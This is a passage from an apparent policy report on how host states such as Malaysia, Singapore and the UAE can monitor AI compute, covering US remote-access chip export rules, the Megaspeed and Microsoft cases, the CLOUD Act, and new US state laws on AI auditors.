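The bureau also now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. It will decide each application individually, taking into account how effective the country's export controls are and how well its authorities work with the bureau.

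Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence. Instead, the exporter reports their transactions to the bureau every month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the number of units and the date.

The exemption gives American hyperscalers an advantage. Microsoft or Google can equip a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore, without a licence if it files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. Over time this would probably give the American companies a larger share of Malaysia's compute, although the American president has talked of restricting their data centres abroad. A Malaysian government that relied on cloud providers for monitoring would then depend mostly on American ones.

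The exemption also depends on the seller correctly identifying who owns the buyer. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report that Nvidia had continued to sell its most advanced chips to companies that were American-owned on paper but under Chinese control. If that is true, a seller who relied on the paper ownership would file monthly reports for a company that needed a licence. The reports would give the bureau a complete record of the chips but name the wrong parent company.

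### What 758 chips can do

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide a Chinese company with up to 757 H100s without reaching the threshold of 12 million. These chips would need 95 standard eight-chip servers. At the price mentioned earlier, about $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost around $24 million.

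Compute accounting shows how far 758 chips are from a frontier training run. At the 35 percent utilisation assumed earlier:

758 × 0.9895 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

At that rate it would take about 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American order of 2023. Even at full speed it would take more than four years. To finish in 90 days at 35 percent of full speed, a developer would need about 37,000 chips, 49 times as many as the rule allows without a licence.

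But 758 chips could still do harm. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At the same efficiency, 758 chips would complete that run in about five months. They would take about 44 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The bureau is also concerned with running finished models, and 758 chips can serve a great many users.

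A low threshold makes it difficult to split up a training run. A customer that wanted 20,000 H100s without triggering the control would have to rent them from at least 27 separate data centres. The rule also adds up capacity across linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as including sites with digital links that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. If the 27 sites worked together on one model, they would arguably count as one, though it isn't obvious how the operator of one site would know about the other 26.

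TPP is easier to check than a number of operations. An inspector can count chips in an afternoon without knowing how hard or how long they have been running. But TPP ignores how long the chips run. A company that rents 758 H100s for a single day passes the threshold after performing about 2 × 10²² operations, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite performing more than 300 times as many.

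### What Malaysia can find out

Malaysia would have struggled to apply any such test itself. The responsible ministry had no data on who was using the country's data centres, and confidentiality clauses in the operators' contracts made that information hard to collect. Even the operators of colocation centres knew little about who was using the machines.

In November 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan 2026) relayed a *New York Times* allegation that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Nobody has publicly proved this. But if the arrangement was as described, YTL's contract would have been with Speedmatrix, and only Speedmatrix would necessarily have known who was using the machines. If a ministry official had asked YTL for a list of its customers,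 a truthful list would not have included Alibaba.

Such an arrangement may have broken American law. The bureau now interprets its 2023 rule as having always covered renting, at least where a Chinese company is the main user of the data centre, meaning that it accounts for more than 50 percent of use. The National Law Review commentary treats this as a retroactive ban. Companies that had relied on the bureau's advice about cloud computing have some reason to feel unfairly treated.

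Malaysia does regulate the movement of the chips themselves. Since July 2025, anyone who wants to export or tranship American AI chips from Malaysia has had to notify the government 30 days in advance. This helps against smuggling but doesn't affect a tenant in Hangzhou who uses the chips remotely, because the chips stay in the data center.

The Malaysian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require data centres to disclose information about their customers. Meanwhile, it has relied on notices. On 24 November 2026, the day Tan reported that the government was preparing an advisory, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida) told data centre operators to block seven entities that the United States had blacklisted. According to Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026), the United States had identified them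 as risks to its national security and foreign policy.

An order like this is about the easiest kind of monitoring a state can do. Mida needs no customer data, no engineers and no judgement of its own about the seven firms, and each operator can search its records for seven names. But a blacklisted firm can rent through a new company with another name, as the tenant in the suitcase story did before anyone had blacklisted it. A colocation operator can only search the names of its direct tenants. And since the ministry doesn't have the customer lists, it can't distinguish an operator that searched and found nothing from one that never searched.

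Mida is also the agency that attracts foreign investors, including data-centre companies, to Malaysia. It may have been the natural choice because it already deals with the operators. But an agency trying to bring a company into the country will be reluctant to ask it awkward questions about its best customers, so the planned disclosure duty would probably work better if another body ran it.

The duty could be quite simple. A colocation operator would name each tenant with more than a set number of chips, each tenant would name anyone to whom it provides more than a set amount of compute, and so on down the chain. In the Speedmatrix case, YTL would have named Speedmatrix, and Speedmatrix would have had to name Alibaba or lie to the government. This wouldn't stop a determined liar, but it would make the lie an offence under Malaysian law, which it may well not be at present.

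### Singapore and the false statement

Singapore already prosecutes people for lying to a seller. In February 2025, its police charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading American suppliers about where servers would end up. Companies in Singapore had bought the servers, which the authorities believed might contain Nvidia chips, and sent them on to Malaysia. The law minister put the value of the transactions at about $390 million.

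The charges don't depend on American export law. Singapore's government has said that it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it will not tolerate companies using their association with Singapore to get around them. Ordinary fraud law lets it act against such companies without enforcing those controls. If a seller asks a customer who will use the machines, a false answer that secures the sale can be a crime in Singapore, whatever the seller's reason for asking.

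The state thereby protects the private check without carrying it out. This takes detectives and prosecutors, which Singapore has, and hardly any knowledge of AI. But it works only if the seller asks the right questions. Before November 2026, suppliers usually asked where the servers would go and which company would own them. A buyer could answer both questions truthfully and then rent every chip to a company in China. The new rule makes sellers ask about remote users as well, so Singapore could also prosecute lies about them as fraud.

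Singapore and Malaysia need each other's help to work out how much compute a Chinese company is using. Many of the companies that buy the chips are registered in Singapore, where the police can find out who owns them by obtaining company records and questioning the directors. Much of the hardware is in Malaysia, where land and electricity are cheaper, so Singaporean investigators cannot enter the data centres. Malaysian inspectors can count the servers but have to ask Singapore who owns the tenant.

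### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has been the region's most public test of private checks. It separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the next two years, according to an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation. That is about 80 times the cost of 758 H100s at the prices above.

Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had made its own inquiry into Megaspeed and had visited several Megaspeed sites, most recently that same week. It said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its chips, and it described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud of a kind that American rules allowed.

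The US Commerce Department, however, was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls, and Singapore's police confirmed they were looking into possible breaches of Singaporean law. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted the company.

None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. An investigation may find no violation, and the American government can put a foreign company on its Entity List without a court's agreement if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against American interests. The blacklisting also does not show that Nvidia's visits were careless, because Nvidia may have counted the chips correctly and found every one in its rack.

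A visit to a data centre shows only where the chips are. The machines look the same whether their user is a bank in Jakarta or an AI company in Beijing. To find out who the users were, Nvidia would have had to read Megaspeed's contracts and trace the owners of its customers. In October 2025 the rules did not clearly require that, and it was not clear that a Chinese tenant would have been a problem. A seller could therefore truthfully report that it had found no diversion while the authorities were worried about who was using the chips.

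Nvidia also had a conflict of interest. It was checking a customer that had just spent a large sum on its products, and an unfavourable finding would have lost it future sales and raised questions about past ones. Its public statement on the affair doubled as a defence of its own conduct. Outsiders could not tell how thorough the visits were, because Nvidia chose the inspectors, the method and the sites, and did not publish the records.

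Under the November rule, a seller in the same position would also have to obtain Megaspeed's own customer checks, including the ownership behind each customer, and could not go ahead without them. But Megaspeed would still supply this information. A cloud company that wanted to conceal a Chinese customer could leave it out or list a front company with a plausible owner, and the seller would still have a complete set of documents to show the bureau. The published duties do not require a back-check, meaning a second, independent look at a sample of the customers. A seller could do one voluntarily, for instance by comparing the number of chips the listed customers rent with the total in the building. If 60,000 chips are running and the declared customers account for 25,000, someone else is using the other 35,000.

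Investigators could make the same comparison, and so could Malaysia or Indonesia if they had both figures. The arithmetic is trivial, but getting the two figures from independent sources is hard. The cloud company supplies the customer list, so only a physical count or the seller's delivery records can give an independent total.

### Independent testing for chips sold to China

The United States has asked for an independent check on chips in one situation, direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule issued in January, ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. The bureau now considers each application on its merits, subject to conditions. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed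 half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States.

Two of the conditions deal with monitoring. The buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and a third-party laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there, may not own a stake in any party to the transaction, and may not be controlled by anyone headquartered in Macau or one of the embargoed countries.

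The laboratory confirms that the chip's technical capabilities, such as its speed and memory bandwidth, match the licence application. An engineer can measure these in a day, and another engineer can reproduce the results. It is much harder to establish who will use the chip remotely over the next four years, and more people have a reason to lie about it. The rule relies on the Chinese buyer for this information, although the buyer has an interest in renting out its chips and is subject to a government that doesn't share the American aim. The exporter does give the bureau lists of intended remote users, which the bureau can compare with later evidence.

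An independent body for the customer checks would be more expensive and much more intrusive. Its staff would have to visit cloud companies, read contracts and trace ownership through several countries, and repeat this work as customers change. But the bureau has already written a requirement of independence into its laboratory conditions, and it could have asked for an outside audit of the checks at large data centres in Southeast Asia. There are more potential auditors there than in China, since accounting firms already trace ownership for banks.

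According to Kenyon, the United States approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than a thousand times the number that a Malaysian data centre may provide to a Chinese company without a licence. The approvals and the licence limit are compatible if Washington's aim is to decide which Chinese companies get American compute and on what terms, but they would make no sense as an attempt to limit how much AI training takes place.

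### Who receives the results

The two American rules produce a good deal of information about data centres abroad, but nearly all of it goes to someone other than the host state.

| Information | Who produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre's customers and their owners | The data centre | The chip seller, which must be able to give it to the bureau |
| Chips delivered to American companies in the five countries | The exporter | The bureau, monthly |
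| Claims that a service is only for a recommender system | The company relying on the exemption | The bureau |
| Technical capabilities of chips bound for China | An American laboratory | The exporter and the bureau |
| Intended remote users of chips bound for China | The exporter | The bureau |

The published duties don't entitle a host state to a copy of this information, though it may see some of it if it asks or has a good relationship with Washington.

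The content also reflects American concerns. Suppose an American, a French and a Chinese company each rent 20,000 H100s in Johor, and each trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. The data-centre control applies only to the Chinese company's share. If the provider is a hyperscaler, the bureau's monthly reports would cover all 60,000 chips, but not what the companies trained or whether they tested the resulting models. A Malaysian government worried about dangerous models would want to know about all three runs, as would an international body checking a treaty limit on training. Conversely, a provider needs a licence to rent 800 chips to a Chinese car manufacturer for crash simulations, even if the manufacturer never trains a language model.

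The rule therefore helps a host state mainly with the second question in the opening table, who uses the clusters, and only for customters with ties to certain countries. It also helps partly with where the clusters are. It provides little information about how much compute a job used and none about whether developers follow safety rules.

Malaysia and Singapore nevertheless have their own reasons to want the information. The bureau has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system. A government accused of tolerating evasion would want to show what it had done. Malaysia would have trouble doing so without customer data, because it would have only Mida's notice to offer in reply to US evidence from American sellers' files.

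Malaysia could improve its position without building a new inspectorate. The operators must now collect ownership records for their suppliers anyway, so Malaysia could require them to send the ministry the same file at the same time, which would cost them very little. The ministry could also ask them to list every customer above a certain size, whatever its nationality, and the number of chips each one uses. A handful of officials could then rule out the customers too small to reach a training threshold.

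Operators would object, correctly, that Malaysia is asking for more than the Americans do. They would also object that some customers might move to Indonesia or Thailand, but this is less of a concern than it would have been two years ago, because the neighbours on the bureau's list all face the same American demands. A customer that moves to Thailand to avoid giving its name to the Malaysian ministry will have to give it to a chip seller there. Chinese customers may be the exception, and might even prefer that Malaysia hold their records rather than the United States. Malaysia could offer to protect their data from foreign governments, but this would not cover the copy that goes to the seller.

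The American rules may not last. The previous scheme for controlling chip exports worldwide, the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in January 2025. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the remote-access controls. Companies may also challenge the new rule in court. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate remote access. If a court ruled that the bureau lacked those powers, or a later administration dropped the rule, sellers would no longer have to ask for customer files and many data centres would stop compiling them, but a disclosure duty in Malaysian law would still apply.

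## Whom a foreign cloud provider answers to: three Microsoft episodes

The new export rules favour American companies in Southeast Asia, so host states there may well end up delegating monitoring to a hyperscaler based in the United States. Such a company must obey American law wherever its servers are, so the US government can make it disclose information, stop serving a customer, or leave the host country.

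Microsoft sells its cloud service, Azure, from more than 60 regions worldwide, according to its *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption*. Since 2024 it has had to explain publicly how it deals with governments in three cases, involving the United Arab Emirates, Israel and the International Criminal Court in The Hague.

### The Emirates: a contract between two companies

In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere. According to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), the Emirates' national security adviser oversees G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was to join its board. The US government had been uneasy about G42's links with China. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company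 G42* (2024) relayed reports that the investment had required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove hardware from the Chinese company Huawei.

The investment came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments, according to Microsoft (2024). It covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that both companies must meet or exceed American standards in all these areas.

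Microsoft has revealed much less about enforcement. It mentions a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards, but names no outside auditor and no authority that the companies report to. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would then be penalising a company it partly owns. The Emirati government probably learns a good deal anyway through its national security adviser, but outsiders cannot know whether anyone independent has examined the customer files.

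The American government has more leverage, because it controls the supply of chips. By late 2025 it had licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 81,900 Nvidia A100 chips to the Emirates, 60,400 of them under the Trump administration. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If "equivalent" refers to peak speed, all the chips together, at 35 percent utilisation, would need about 129 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft says it uses the chips to give customers access to finished models, and they are probably not all in one cluster, but the Emirates clearly have enough compute for questions about large training runs to arise.

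In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and approves all Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned corporations. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are on the list until 6 April 2027, and to stay on it they must become American companies by then or apply again. The American Commerce Secretary decides on applications after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Emirati authorities have no vote under the rule.

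The November 2026 rule still requires a licence for advanced chips bound for the Emirates. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities, presumably those on the July list. Approval does not override the American restrictions on particular uses, so G42 would probably still need a licence to rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

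G42 therefore has good reason to screen carefully for Chinese customers, since its supply of chips depends on American approval. It has no comparable reason to report an unsafe training run by an American or Emirati developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but the officer's job is to stop the diversion of American goods.

### Israel: evidence in Microsoft's own records

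In May 2025, responding to months of criticism over its work for the Israeli Ministry of Defense, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied.

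On 6 August the *Guardian* and two partner outlets published an investigation based on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes. According to the documents, servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, and servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. The journalists could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

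Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days after the report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to review the allegations. On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had switched off certain storage and AI services for one unit in the ministry. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, which had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

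The evidence that persuaded Microsoft to act was therefore in its own business records. Its reviewers found it less than six weeks after journalists told them where to look. The earlier review had asked more broadly whether the company's technology had harmed people, and had found nothing. A host state that asks a provider whether any customer is breaking the rules may also get an honest but useless answer.

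IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* likewise credits journalists and the legal review, rather than staff criticism or whistleblowing, with triggering Microsoft's action. That may understate the staff's role, since somebody with access to the internal documents must have leaked them.

Know-your-customer checks would not have raised the alarm, because Microsoft knew who its customer was. Microsoft says it didn't know the purpose of the storage, but the amount was on the bill. If Dutch law had required providers to report very large foreign users, the Dutch authorities would have learned that another country's defence ministry was storing thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands, and could have asked why. None of Microsoft's public accounts mentions a report to the Dutch authorities. Malaysia could require providers to report large chip rentals, which would prompt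 its authorities to ask the same question about a training run.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, promised five improvements. One was to review how the company manages security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. Governments grant these clearances to Microsoft's local employees, who may then learn things they are not allowed to tell their own head office. +972 Magazine reported that some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had once served in Unit 8200.

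Press accounts suggest this was a real concern. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, and whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. The head of the subsidiary left, and JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* relayed a report that the French office had taken over responsibility for the subsidiary. The competing loyalty here was to the customer's government rather than to Washington. A state that negotiates monitoring with a hyperscaler's headquarters therefore can't assume that local staff have told headquarters what they know.

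Switching off the services had a limited effect. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A developer turned away by one provider can likewise take its training run to another, so a host state would need every large provider on its territory to follow the same rules.

### Making a provider disclose

In 2013 American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's e-mails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court sided with it. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question the following month by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its possession, custody or control, whether it keeps them in Virginia, Dublin, Johor or anywhere else.

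Investigators still generally need a warrant based on probable cause to get the contents of messages and files, but a subpoena or a less demanding court order is enough for customer and billing records. A provider can challenge a demand that would force it to break a foreign law. The Act itself allows this challenge only when the law belongs to a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For other countries, the provider must rely on an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the two countries' interests. A court can also forbid the provider from telling anyone about the demand.

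On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. He could hardly have given that guarantee, because Microsoft can resist a demand it considers unlawful but can't promise to defy a valid order from an American court.

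The records that matter most for monitoring AI training are the less protected kind. Names, owners, chip counts and hours of use are business records, and the provider must be able to read them to act as a delegate. If a host state made a hyperscaler compile a file on every large customer, American investigators could demand the same file, possibly without the host state's knowledge. They would learn which foreign companies are training large models, when they started and roughly how large the models are.

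American law generally bars providers from giving the contents of customers' communications directly to foreign governments, except under an agreement like the British one, but this ban does not cover customer and usage records. A host state could therefore require regular reports on chip counts and running times without asking the provider to break that law. A more likely obstacle is a classified contract with the American government, which might require the provider to keep even the customer's name secret.

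### Making a provider stop serving someone

On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The order bars American people and companies from providing Khan with funds, goods or services. Deliberate violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

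Accounts differ on what happened to Khan's e-mail. In *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, Quell (2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment. In heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, Smith denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court.

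The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". So an official lost his account, while the court as an institution kept its services. The statement does not specify who disconnected him. Microsoft may have done it, or the court's own administrators may have after Microsoft explained the alternative. Who did it matters for judging Microsoft's conduct, but much less for a state deciding whether to depend on the company, because the prosecutor lost his e-mail either way.

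In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Zendis, a company owned by the German state.

Sanctions could disrupt monitoring in a similar way. Suppose a host state's AI regulator demands usage records from an American provider because it suspects an American laboratory of an undeclared training run. The US government regards the demand as harassment and sanctions the head of the regulator. The provider's lawyers would have to decide whether sending her the monthly report is a forbidden service, and would probably advise waiting for the Treasury's permission. The reports might resume under another official's name, but a training run lasting two or three months could be over by then.

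Of the cases here, the sanctions on Khan show most directly how a home government can interfere with a foreign institution through a provider. At first the American government sanctioned only him, so Microsoft could keep serving hundreds of his colleagues. The government later sanctioned several of the court's judges. If it sanctioned the court as a whole, American companies would need an exemption or a licence to keep serving the court.

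### Making a provider leave

On 20 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule took effect, President Trump told reporters that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. According to the Associated Press, his reason was that China would "take all of them". He gave no details of enforcement and said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan.

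He also left unclear whether he meant a ban or a tax. The Associated Press quoted him as saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", while Gulf News quoted him as saying that companies could build abroad but would pay the tax. TechRadar's *We're going to keep it all in this country* relayed a BBC report that he had singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland. Finland belongs to NATO and is not a major hub for Chinese customers, so the threat seems to cover allies too.

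The legal basis is unsettled. The American constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so a new tax on foreign data centres would ordinarily need a statute. Export controls would be quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security could end the licence exemption for American companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and could remove names from its list in the Emirates. The rule on the Emirates took effect on 10 July, four days before it was published, and the bureau did not have to consult the public first.

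Stopping a data centre in Finland this way would be harder, because the November rule had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and with it the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The administration had given up its simplest way to keep American chips out of Finland one day before the president said he wanted them kept in the United States, though it could write a new rule.

The threat concerns new construction, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of buildings abroad would be reluctant to abandon them. But a host state should still consider how the provider's departure would affect its monitoring. If the company took its chips with it, there would be less left to monitor. If it sold the building and the chips to a local firm, the cluster would remain, but the state might lose the customer records, the monitoring software and the people who understood both.

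If a host state already received customer records at the same time as the chip sellers did, it would at least know how many chips the building held and who was renting them on the day the provider left.

### Safeguards and local providers

Cloud companies have responded to these worries in several ways, the oldest of which is data residency. For most Azure services, the customer can choose the region, and Microsoft commits to storing the data only there. This helps with privacy laws that restrict where data may go, but does little against the CLOUD Act, whose reach depends on who controls the data.

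Encryption offers more protection if the customer holds the keys and the provider never sees them, because a provider ordered to hand over files could then produce only scrambled ones. That would protect a developer's code and data, but not the billing and usage records that make a provider useful as a delegate.

Smith also announced in April 2025 that Microsoft would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments, and would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could carry on. Going to court cannot guarantee that Microsoft would win, but it can delay a suspension. If a court froze an order for three months while it heard the case, the delay could cover most of a large training run. If no court froze it, Microsoft would have to comply while it argued its case.

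A host state could add a clause requiring the provider to confirm each month that no legal order limits what it reports. A missing confirmation would warn the state without the provider having to disclose the order. Some internet companies have published similar notices about secret surveillance demands, though American courts have never clearly decided whether a company may stop publishing these notices to signal that it has received a demand.

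Locally run clouds go further. In France, the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini set up a joint venture called Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud software from data centres that Microsoft does not operate. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, has the same purpose in Germany. If Microsoft has no access to the machines, an American order to Microsoft should produce nothing. But the local operator still needs Microsoft's updates, and an American ban on supplying them would leave it with software that becomes less secure over time.

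An earlier German attempt ended after a few years. From 2016 Microsoft ran a separate German cloud in which T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and later closed the service. A state with a small market should not count on a large cloud provider keeping up a special arrangement for it.

| Safeguard | Forced disclosure of monitoring records | Forced suspension | Forced departure |
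|---|---|---|---|
| Storing data in the host state | No protection | No protection | Helps if the state can secure the records |
| Customer-held encryption keys | No protection, since the provider must read these records | No protection | No protection |
| Promise to litigate | May delay it | May delay it | May delay it |
| Local operator using American software | Strong, if the American company has no access | Software works for a while without updates | Local staff and machines remain |
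| Local provider with its own software | Strong, if it has no business in the United States | Still needs American chips | Local staff and machines remain |

The last row looks best for a host state that fears the US government, but a local provider can still depend on American chips. G42, for example, depends on them so heavily that the United States can offer it a choice between becoming an American company and reapplying for access.

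Local providers have loyalties too. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42. If an Emirati ministry trained a model above a treaty threshold in a G42 data centre, the company would have to report a ministry of the same government, and a foreign inspector would give that report little weight. Much the same is true in any country when a conglomerate with close ties to the ruling party owns the data centre.

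+972 Magazine reported that in 2022 Israel's justice ministry worried that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict their services to Israel over human rights violations. Amazon and Google, which had won the government's main cloud contract, committed to building data centres inside Israel to keep official data out of the reach of foreign regulators, according to The Decoder. The arrangement that protects Israel from foreign pressure also makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise what the Israeli state does with the machines. Microsoft, which had no such contract, eventually applied its own terms of service to cut off a military customer in Israel, one of America's closest allies. An Israeli company would have found it very difficult to do the same.

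So whether a foreign or a local provider makes the better delegate depends on whose training run is being monitored. An American hyperscaler is a poor choice for monitoring the American government and its contractors, and a national champion has the same problem with its own ministries. A host state could use both. The local company that supplies the building and the electricity could count the chips and meter the power, and the American tenant could report its customers' names and the hours they used. Hiding a run would then require the cooperation of two firms that answer to different governments. This arrangement would be weaker in Abu Dhabi, because Microsoft owns part of G42 and Microsoft's president took a seat on G42's board.

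## Accredited AI auditors: the first laws and proposals

Cloud providers can count a customer's chips and hours, but their contracts usually keep them from seeing its code, and their home governments can interfere with what they report. An auditor could examine the developer directly, but the host state would then depend on another private firm and would need a way to tell whether that firm was competent and independent. Several American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Some of them use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

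### Illinois: compulsory audits without accreditation

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement applies no earlier than 1 January 2028 and no sooner than 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. The Act generally tracks California's 2025 frontier AI law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

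The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The ban probably covers shares and similar stakes, since banning audit fees would make paid audits impossible. It would not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again.

No public body accredits the auditors. They must have shown competence in frontier model safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but few such standards exist for AI. The developer therefore decides whether an auditor is competent, at least until the state objects.

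According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes with parts blacked out. The public gets a summary and a redacted report. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer has 30 days to publish both and submit them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

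Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general, whereas DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are the developers' own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, a developer with an undemanding plan could pass its audit easily.

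The law uses training compute mainly to decide which developers it covers, and each developer calculates its own. If a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but claims to have used 9 × 10²⁵, it does not have to hire an auditor, so no auditor will discover the mistake.

### California and Connecticut: accreditation without compulsory audits

California has taken almost the opposite approach to Illinois. Its Government Operations Agency must set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and the methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

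An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. A company might still hire one to prepare for a lawsuit, since an audit that follows one of the identified standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

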